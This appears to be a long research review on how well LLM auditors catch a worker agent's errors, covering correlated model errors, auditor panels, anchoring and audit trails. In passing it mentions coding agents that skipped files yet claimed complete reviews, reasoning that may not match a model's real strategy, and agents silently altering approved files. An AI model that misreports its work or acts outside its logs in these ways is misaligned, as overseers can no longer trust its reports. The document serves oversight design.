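How much does it help if the auditor and the worker run on different models? Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this with the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Whenever two models were both wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
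|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

In the HuggingFace collection, sharing a developer raised the rate at which models agreed on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities.

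Agreement on wrong answers matters because auditors often solve the problem themselves and compare results, as Zhou and colleagues found. Such an auditor accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the worker. Suppose the auditor errs on half of the questions the worker gets wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If it chose among the wrong options at random, it would accept about 17 percent of the worker's errors. If it chose the worker's wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both erred, it would accept 30 percent.

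Kim, Garg and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Weaker models scored too high, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low, because the key was wrong on some questions they had answered correctly. An auditor with the same gaps in knowledge would miss errors it shares with a weaker worker and flag correct answers from a stronger one.

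Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models judged written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise just because both models are good. Their measure starts from the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

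Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they instead match on 91 percent, they are halfway between the 82 percent expected by chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version of this measure, called CAPA, also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how much probability each model assigns to each option.

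Nine models acted as auditors, judging answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but the smaller model scored only 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions. It marked 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, and that model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version. The bias extended beyond model families, with all nine auditors giving higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

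This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Goel and colleagues point out that a proper test would need to make a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody can do reliably. Style could contribute too, because models with similar mistakes may also write alike.

They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers and found that better models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, stronger auditors will miss fewer errors, but the errors they miss will increasingly be ones that strong workers make.

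The evidence for this trend is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than those written by weaker models. Some of that difference may come from how they measured it, since two programs with very different numbers of failures can't fail on exactly the same tests. Both leaderboard studies date from 2025, so they don't show whether the newest models are still converging.

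### Nine auditors, two votes

Correlation also limits what a developer gains from a large panel. The effective number of auditors is the number of independent auditors whose average verdict would be as reliable as that of the actual panel. For *k* auditors with an average correlation of φ between pairs,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Three auditors with a correlation of 0.34 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.5. The effective number can never exceed 1/φ, where φ is the correlation, so at 0.53 even a thousand auditors would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

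Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent auditors. A calculation that does not assume all pairs of models are equally correlated gave 2.16.

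Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently, and repeated the comparison on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (another collection) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
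| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main test, the panel scored 22 percentage points below independent voting and no better than its best member. On the other three tasks, it scored worse than its best member. A developer would need questions with known answers to identify that member, so the comparison slightly overstates how easily one model could replace the panel.

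Five models were worth 1.96 independent auditors on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. Removing some members improved the panel's accuracy. It rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Giving more weight to more accurate models raised accuracy on the main test from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Another established method, which estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement, lowered it to 70.7 percent. Across all four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A third method, which uses the correlations to set the weights, closed about 21 percent on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

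No rule for combining votes can produce the right answer when every vote is wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent had the errors been independent.

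Part of the overlap may come from the task. People often disagree about what a sentence implies, and the models may share a reasonable reading that most annotators did not choose. But on 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike, lowering the effective number to 1.94. Kohli did not test longer tasks such as code review, where the correlations could differ.

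### How far the overlap reaches

A shared developer explains little of the overlap in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined how much it helps to pair models from different families. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, and both models in each pair judged the same true and false claims. For this comparison, they used a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a claim as true.

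With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share that both accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

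The formula for two auditors shows why the benefit is so small. If both auditors miss 20 percent of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the auditor from the other family misses 26 percent instead of 20, the share returns to 9.8 percent. An auditor's miss rate can therefore matter as much as its family. Individual pairs jointly accepted from 0.5 to 29 percent of the false claims, so a developer can't predict how a pair will perform from the names of the models.

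Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their answers. It can't expose the rest, because models that both reject the true claim and accept the false one give consistent answers.

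Even a different kind of auditor may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models give only a probability for each permitted verdict, while the other three reason in writing before they answer. All five judged work such as essays and chatbot replies against the same written criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human ratings.

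The language models repeated 96.0 percent of Jev's verdicts and 86.5 percent of the Decider's on the errors that each decision model had made most confidently. If the errors were independent, these rates would be 50.3 and 47.9 percent. Using each developer's more expensive model lowered the observed rates only to 94.8 and 79.8 percent.

The Decider's confident errors on a set of essays by English learners were an exception. The language models repeated them no more often than they would have if their errors were independent of the Decider's, but they were still wrong every time. In 20 of 36 verdicts, they gave an even lower grade than the Decider's, which was already too low. An auditor that re-graded these essays would often have disagreed with the Decider without correcting it.

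Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on datasets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of those items. The models may also have lacked grading conventions that the raters knew, or they may all tend not to give top marks. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these explanations from the influence of shared training. They did find one direct link between developers in the Decider, which is built on a Qwen model from Alibaba. Perplexity's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the compared models, to label some of the Decider's training examples.

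## What makes auditors' errors less alike?

An auditor from another company may still share many of the worker's blind spots. But the builder of a pipeline can also change what the auditor reads, its tools, its job and when it gives its verdict. Some of these changes help an auditor catch more errors of every kind, but its misses become less like the worker's or another auditor's only when a change affects which kinds of errors it catches.

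### Another model family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to general knowledge. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The team measured what a check is worth if the worker keeps trying until the auditor accepts an answer:

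gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a worker gets 60 of 100 answers right. An auditor from another family accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the worker's 60 percent. An auditor from the worker's own family accepts the same 54 right answers but 28 wrong ones, and the gain is only 6 points. An auditor that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if the worker is nearly always right.

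When Lu and colleagues let workers retry up to ten times, the measure predicted well which pairs would improve most. The improvement can be smaller than the measure suggests, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't help if the worker keeps getting the same problem wrong.

On average, gains were largest when the auditor and worker came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or another model in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even across families, auditors accepted more of a worker's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more alike.

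These averages probably exaggerate the effect of model family. When a model checks its own work, a stronger auditor is always paired with a stronger worker, which makes fewer errors, and those errors are harder for any auditor to catch.

There were also exceptions. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from checking themselves than the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of the older models' solutions. Checking also brought larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where an auditor needs much the same knowledge as the worker.

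### More prompts or more families?

An easier way to vary a panel is to give one model several differently worded prompts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, compared this with adding model families. It used seven models from different developers, each with three prompts, for a total of 21 auditors. The auditors checked 12,726 product descriptions to see whether the text supported a stated detail, such as the colour of a laptop stand.

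The average error correlation was 0.53 between auditors on the same model and 0.34 between auditors from different families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent auditors, according to the formula for the effective number of auditors. Seven models with one prompt each would be equivalent to about 2.3, so the other 14 auditors add very little independent information.

| Panel | Auditors | Average accuracy | Best panel of this type |
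|---|---|---|---|
| One family, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One family, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Three families, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Seven families, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% | – |
| Seven families, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% | – |

Panels of three auditors did 1.9 points better on average when they used three model families than when they used one family with three prompts. But the best single family, with three prompts, beat the average mixed panel. A builder who knows which model is best at the task may therefore gain as much from using that model as from mixing families.

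The reference labels favour large, mixed panels. For 89 percent of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because most of the 21 auditors agreed with it. A panel that resembles the full one will tend to match those labels even when the labels are wrong. This effect is probably small, since an expert who checked 400 of those labels overturned only 12, but the 1.9-point difference is also small.

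### One review from each model

Reviewing a long document is harder than assigning a product one of three labels, because the reviewer has to find the errors first. Song (2026) studied this harder task in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the same 30 documents and programs as the earlier test of fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models carried out 900 reviews in total.

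Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 percent). One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7 percent). Of those 85, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their findings had been independent, they would have shared about 24 errors and found about 96 in total.

The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was much smaller. On the 29 items with complete records, it found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude by itself.

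Caution is also needed because Song worked alone and the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check them against. Song excluded 14 failed sessions, and also one run of 30 self-reviews because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The main comparison also uses high-scoring runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

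Language may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. Song did not check the matches by hand.

The best reviewer differed between code and documents. Song scored each reviewer with a measure that combines recall and precision. Claude scored 40.7 percent on code and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 percent, but on documents Claude scored 24.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 percent. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

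An outside model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9 percent of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, according to a rough keyword count. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature did not exist when it did.

### What a fresh context leaves unchanged

A fresh context seems to have little effect on which errors an auditor can see. Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, as a share of all the errors that either review found:

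| Reviews compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in its original session and Claude in a fresh one | 59.9% |
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

If the fresh context had changed what Claude noticed, the first figure should have been lower than the second. Changing the model did lower the overlap, although the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be partly because it found fewer errors.

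A fresh session is still the better place for a repeat review, as Song's earlier experiment showed.

### Verdicts before discussion

A fresh context loses much of its value if it includes another auditor's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

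Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when shown the note. The note cut the share of passing texts by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest for code review.

The team then asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether real business messages complied with a set of rules. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these when it did not see the old label and 11.3 percent when it did. In another set, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly without seeing an earlier verdict, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when shown that label as an earlier verdict. Showing auditors one another's verdicts can therefore make their errors more alike, even if they run on different models.

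A warning to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the loss of accuracy on that second set of messages, but it did not reduce the verdict's effect on scores in the one scoring task where the team tried it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that effect larger. It is more reliable to withhold the earlier verdict and have each auditor commit to its own before any discussion.

*Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a study of a system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions, also changes the order of the steps instead of the prompt, so the judge gives its verdict without seeing the earlier score. A further problem it raises is that an ordinary rule elsewhere in the pipeline may read that score and override the judge, so that the independent verdict doesn't affect the decision.

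The worker's answer can influence an auditor too. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a judge that solves the task before it reads the worker's solution. In a programming task about merging intervals, an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 candidate solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another. It located the faulty line, explained the line's effect and cited the line as a reason for full marks. The judge accepted none of the solutions when it had to commit to its own first.

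But on another task the judge's own answer was wrong, and it compared every candidate with that wrong answer. Solving the task first makes the auditor independent of the worker's answer, but the audit can only be as good as the auditor's own solution. If both agents run on the same model, they may well reach the same wrong answer separately.

### The same model with new evidence

A different model is not always available, especially when the worker already runs on the best one. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor running on the same model as the worker can still improve the results if it has competing attempts to compare, a narrow job and access to the source files.

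The system starts with ten attempts at the same task. One auditor agent looks for claims on which the attempts differ and searches the files for evidence that settles them. Another tries to refute the claims on which all the attempts agree. The two auditors work in separate contexts. The same model then reads both sets of findings in a fresh context, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

Suppose three attempts report a company's revenue. Two use the draft accounts and give 100 million, one uses the final accounts and gives 120 million, and all three give the currency as dollars. The first auditor finds in the version history that the final accounts replace the draft. The second finds that the source figures are in euros. Comparing the attempts could not have exposed the currency error because all three made it.

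Zhang and colleagues tested this on five collections of office, coding and professional tasks, using the same model as worker and auditor:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads the ten attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The same judge with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
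| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The full system scored 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 points higher with Claude. Some of this gain comes from access to files and tools, which improved the plain judge by 2.1 points with Gemini and 1.0 with Claude. Giving each auditor a narrower job also helped, since putting both auditors in one context lowered the score by 0.8 points with either model. Removing the written checklists, which describe common mistakes and how to test for them, lowered it by more than 2 points.

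Language models graded many of these tasks, and some were the same models that did the work, so a bias toward familiar output could have inflated the gains. But the full system also gained 4.9 points with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude on a set of spreadsheet tasks, which software graded by comparing the cells with a reference workbook.

These results show that an audit can still be useful when the auditor shares a model with the agent it checks, but not that it is as good as an audit by another model, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left other models out. The method also needs ten attempts at every task. Choosing among them cost a further $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and the version that also made corrections cost about three times as much.

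More information can also mislead an auditor. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when documents were out of date. When the judges also received an incomplete record, they missed problems that they had caught from the texts alone. After being told that the record was incomplete or less authoritative, three of the four judges caught most of those problems again, but the false alarms also returned. The judges seemed to switch from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case. An auditor of the retailer report could make the same mistake by treating the researcher's file as authoritative without opening the accounts.

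### An order to refute

The VeriHarness agent that attacks shared claims has a different objective from an ordinary reviewer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a prompt to give its stricter verifier a similar objective. The verifier must challenge an answer by default, target its weakest claim, and accept it only if every claim is specific and well supported.

Telling an auditor to object can make it less lenient, but can't give it knowledge its model lacks. It may also produce false alarms unless the auditor has to support its objections. VeriHarness requires its refuter to back objections with evidence, and on one collection of professional tasks the refuter never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right.

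However, the refuter missed many shared errors. In about 70 percent of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. Using the refuter alone still improved the system's score by about 3 points over a single attempt. Using only the agent that settles disagreements improved it by more than 4 points, and using both improved it by over 6.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, warns that a claim can survive attempts to refute it because the proposer and the verifier both accept the same false lemma. Numerical checks can also miss errors. Some checks in the paper's own test used only one set of random numbers, so they could have confirmed a claim that fails on another set.

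### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between auditors, or between several attempts at a task, shows where to look. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from Claude's attempts at professional tasks. When the attempts disagreed about a claim, at least one was right 74 percent of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47 percent of the time. Taking a vote would therefore have discarded many correct answers that an auditor with access to the sources could have found.

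Of the claims on which all ten attempts agreed, 34 percent were wrong. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy in SynthAVE's panel of seven different models. Its accuracy was 98.8 percent when more than 85 percent of the auditors agreed and 65.1 percent when fewer than half did. An expert also checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. The panel had an easier task, however, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from mixing models.

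Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheap way to detect disagreement. A second model reads the worker's answer without writing anything, and software records the probability that this model gave to each token. The score, called perplexity, is high when the answer surprises the second model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the second model gave each token in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If both probabilities are 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

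To test the score, Gorbett and Jana calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would score higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the worker's own uncertainty. The advantage comes from errors that the worker makes confidently and the second model does not share.

On those questions, a second model of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one. On trivia questions with a supporting text, a stronger second model helped, probably because a model of equal ability often lacked the same facts. With one pair of equally accurate models, the score fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the worker's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

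The second model can also answer the question itself, and software can then compare the two answers. This takes more compute than measuring perplexity, but it scored 0.90 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Perplexity can be used only if the second model's developer gives access to its token probabilities.

None of these methods detects a mistake that every model makes. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of three language models, it repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by the decision model Jev.

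### A capable auditor or a different one?

If there is only one auditor, the best choice is the one that misses the fewest of the worker's errors at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Being different from the worker helps only if it improves those two rates, so a capable model from the worker's own family may be a better auditor than a weaker model from another family.

A second auditor helps only by catching what the first one misses. Kohli found that adding an auditor whose votes mostly repeat the others' can even lower a panel's accuracy.

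A builder can measure how alike auditors' errors are before choosing among them. The test needs a set of the worker's faulty outputs, labelled by people or by deterministic checks. The set should include errors that clients or later tests exposed, because one drawn only from the current auditor's objections would leave out every error that auditor missed. Planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones. Each candidate auditor then judges every output without seeing the others' verdicts.

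Rearranging the earlier formula for shared misses gives the correlation between two auditors, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates and *b* is the share of faulty outputs that both miss:

φ = (*b* − *m*₁*m*₂) / √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose the set has 200 faulty outputs and the current auditor misses 60 of them. Two candidates might do as follows:

| Candidate | Misses alone | Misses shared with the current auditor | φ | Current auditor's misses that it catches |
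|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, same family | 50 | 35 | 0.50 | 25 of 60 |
| Weaker model, other family | 70 | 26 | 0.11 | 34 of 60 |

The stronger model would be the better replacement for the current auditor, but if the current auditor stays, the weaker model would be the better one to add. The last column matters more for this decision than the correlation φ, because a poor auditor can have a low φ and still catch little.

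Sixty misses are barely enough for such a comparison, because the weaker model's catch rate of 57 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 69 percent on a larger set. The candidates should also judge a sample of sound outputs, since a second auditor with the power to block work adds its own false alarms. If the pipeline produces both code and documents, the builder should test each separately, because the best pair for one may not be best for the other.

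## What should be recorded when work passes between agents?

An audit trail is the stored record of what each agent received, produced, decided and approved. A builder can compare auditors on past errors only if this record includes the faulty outputs and the verdicts on them. The entries for handoffs matter most, because that is where mistakes spread from one agent to the next.

### Questions the trail must answer

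Suppose that six months after receiving the retailer report, the client asks where the growth rate came from. Someone who had no part in the work should be able to use the trail to answer these questions about every handoff:

- What did the agent receive? The answer should include the user's original request, not just another agent's summary of it.
- What did the agent produce? The trail needs the exact version that the next agent received.
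- What evidence did it use? A web link is not enough, because the page may change. The trail should keep a copy, or at least name the document, version and page.
- Which model and instructions did it run on? A developer can change either without any visible sign in the output.
- Who approved the output, and under what rule?
- What changed as a result? It might be a saved file, a sent message or a payment.

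Rerunning the agents can't reliably recover the answers, because a language model may respond differently the second time, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then.

The harness should write these records, because it already handles every message and tool call. An agent's own account is less reliable, as with the coding agents that skipped files and then claimed a complete review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, also warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the strategy it follows. That reasoning is worth keeping as a clue, but a figure still needs a source.

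### One handoff, field by field

Here is an invented record for the retailer example, in which an auditor checks the researcher's file before the writer can open it. The researcher first submits the outdated revenue figure, and the auditor rejects it. The record includes hashes, which are short strings that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes its hash.

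| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 12 | 13 |
| Task | Retailer report, R-118 | Retailer report, R-118 |
| Sender and receiver | Researcher to writer | Researcher to writer |
| Time submitted | 12 March 2026, 09:14 | 12 March 2026, 09:31 |
| User's request, word for word | "One page on the retailer, with revenue growth from 2024 to 2025" | Same |
| Other input | None | Rejection in record 12 |
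| Researcher's model and instructions | Model A, release 3; researcher instructions, version 7 | Same |
| Output | Revenue file, version 1: $40 million in 2024, $46 million in 2025 | Revenue file, version 2: $42 million in 2024, $46 million in 2025 |
| Hash of output | 7c1e… | e94b… |
| Evidence | 2024 accounts, page 31; 2025 accounts, page 31 | 2025 accounts, page 31 and note on page 58 |
| Deterministic checks | Both years present, same currency: pass | Both years present, same currency: pass |
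| Auditor's model and instructions | Model B, release 5; auditor instructions, version 4 | Same |
| Files the auditor opened | Both sets of accounts | 2025 accounts |
| Rule applied | Rule 4, version 2: use the latest published figure for each year | Same |
| Verdict and reason | Reject: the 2025 accounts restate 2024 revenue as $42 million | Approve: both figures match the 2025 accounts |
| What changed | Version 1 went into quarantine; the writer's folder stayed empty | Version 2 is in the writer's folder |
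| Resolution | Record 13 replaces this output | Closes the rejection in record 12 |
| Hash of previous record | Hash of record 11 | Hash of record 12 |
| Signed by | Pipeline controller | Pipeline controller |

With this record, the client can trace the 9.5 percent growth rate to a page in the accounts. The record also keeps the rejected version, which the developer needs to count how often the researcher copies outdated figures and how often the auditor catches them.

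The harness uses its own log of tool calls to record which files the auditor opened. It confirms the last change by listing the contents of the writer's folder. If a person had approved the file, the record would also need their name and a copy of what they saw, because someone who saw only a summary would not have checked the figures.

### EnviSmart's four phases

EnviSmart, a working system that prepares and publishes environmental data at Florida International University, keeps similar records. Guan, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* that publication is hard to undo, partly because each published dataset gets a permanent identifier for other researchers to cite. EnviSmart therefore separates preparing data from the authority to publish it. Worker agents prepare files but cannot publish them, validators can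 read files but not change them, and only publication agents can write to the public platforms.

Every handoff goes through four phases:

1. Prepare: the sending agent packages its output with its provenance, the recorded origin of the data and the steps it has passed through.
2. Validate: the receiving agent or a separate validator checks the package. For Florida data, one deterministic check requires every latitude to lie between 24.5 and 31.0 degrees, and the log records any value outside that range.
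3. Approve: the system writes the results to the audit trail. If a check fails, it blocks the handoff and refers the problem upwards.
4. Commit: an approved output becomes the next agent's input, and an unapproved one goes into quarantine, so the pipeline does not carry it forward.

The audit trail is a database with separate tables for messages between agents, approval decisions, the history of each dataset, audits and model calls. An ordinary query can show which operations ran on a dataset, which agent ran them, when, and whether the result passed its checks.

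Guan and colleagues report an incident that occurred while agents were publishing data from 2,452 water-monitoring stations. One agent had used the wrong coordinate fields, so the map files had a valid format but showed the stations clustered in the wrong places. The first spatial check caught the error, and the system blocked publication. The agent that had prepared the files found the cause and regenerated all five, and the publishing agent then checked the coordinate ranges itself. The repair took 80 minutes, and no user saw the faulty maps.

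The trail contains linked entries for the detection, the repair and the second check. Another entry records a correction to a file's storage location. That correction ensured that the publishing agent used the audited version instead of a local copy.

The preparing and auditing agents both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Guan and colleagues, the preparing agent missed all four errors in its own output and the auditing agent caught all four. This supports having a separate agent check the work, but it doesn't measure what share of errors the auditor catches, because an error that both agents missed would not appear in the trail. It is also unclear which four errors they counted, because their published list of incidents has five entries, of which only the wrong coordinates and the misplaced file are clearly faults.

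EnviSmart's developers also found that stored records can become useless if their references break. The system keeps its rules and procedures as linked entries, and 16 links in an early version pointed to rules that did not exist. Agents and operators stopped using the links and searched by hand. The developers then added deterministic checks that reject broken links. The sample record above would need similar protection, because readers couldn't look up "rule 4, version 2" if nobody had kept version 2.

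### Testing a log against the world

An audit trail can be complete and well organised but still wrong about what happened. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a test for this that covers irreversible actions, such as deleting a file from a remote store or sending an email. For each action, the software that runs the agent logs the request, the decision, and then either a successful execution or an error, all under the same request number.

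The test compares two lists. One contains every change to a set of files between a snapshot taken before the run and another taken afterwards. The other contains every action that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The log passes only if the lists match:

observed changes (operation, target) = executed actions in the log (operation, target)

The rule works in both directions, so every change needs a matching record and every record needs a matching change. Suppose the retailer pipeline has permission to save the report and delete the quarantined revenue file, and the log shows that it did both. Here are three ways the log could fail:

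| What the snapshots show | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The report is new, the quarantined file is gone, and the approved revenue file has changed | A change has no record. The writer may have altered a figure to fit its draft. |
| The report is new, but the quarantined file is still there | A record has no change. The deletion may have failed without an error message, so another agent could still find the $40 million figure. |
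| The quarantined file is gone, but the report is in another client's folder | The rule fails in both directions. The record of saving the report has no matching change, and the change in the other folder has no record. |

The rule can't detect incorrect content saved in the approved location. Suppose the auditor approves a report that gives growth as 9.5 percent, but the writer uses the approved name to save a report that gives it as 15 percent. Both lists still contain "save report". A developer can detect the change by storing the hash of the approved report and comparing it with the hash of the saved one.

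Metere lists other gaps, including agents that read and leak data without changing anything, and outsiders who change the files during the run. Because the comparison uses only two snapshots, it also misses any unrecorded change that an agent reverses before the second one.

Metere tested the rule in 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth had no faults, and each of the others had one planted fault, such as an unrecorded change, an invented record, an action that silently failed or an action on the wrong target. The rule passed every clean run and caught every fault. But each planted fault breaks the rule by definition, so this result shows only that the program applies the rule correctly, not how often such faults occur in real pipelines. Outside a simulation, the second list can be hard to check, because an email or a payment takes effect on someone else's systems. The developer might need a delivery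 receipt or a bank statement instead of a snapshot.

### Chained hashes and signatures

An accurate log could be edited later, but a chain of hashes makes such edits detectable. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a hash chain designed for agents that belong to different organisations and have no coordinator. Each agent does part of a task and chooses which agent gets the rest.

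Every message contains the task number, time, step number, deadline, sender, receiver, finished work, remaining work and the list of agents allowed to take part. It also contains the hash of the message before it. The sender then signs the new message's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature:

message *i* = (fields for step *i*, hash of message *i* − 1)

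signature *i* = Sign(sender's secret key, hash of message *i*)

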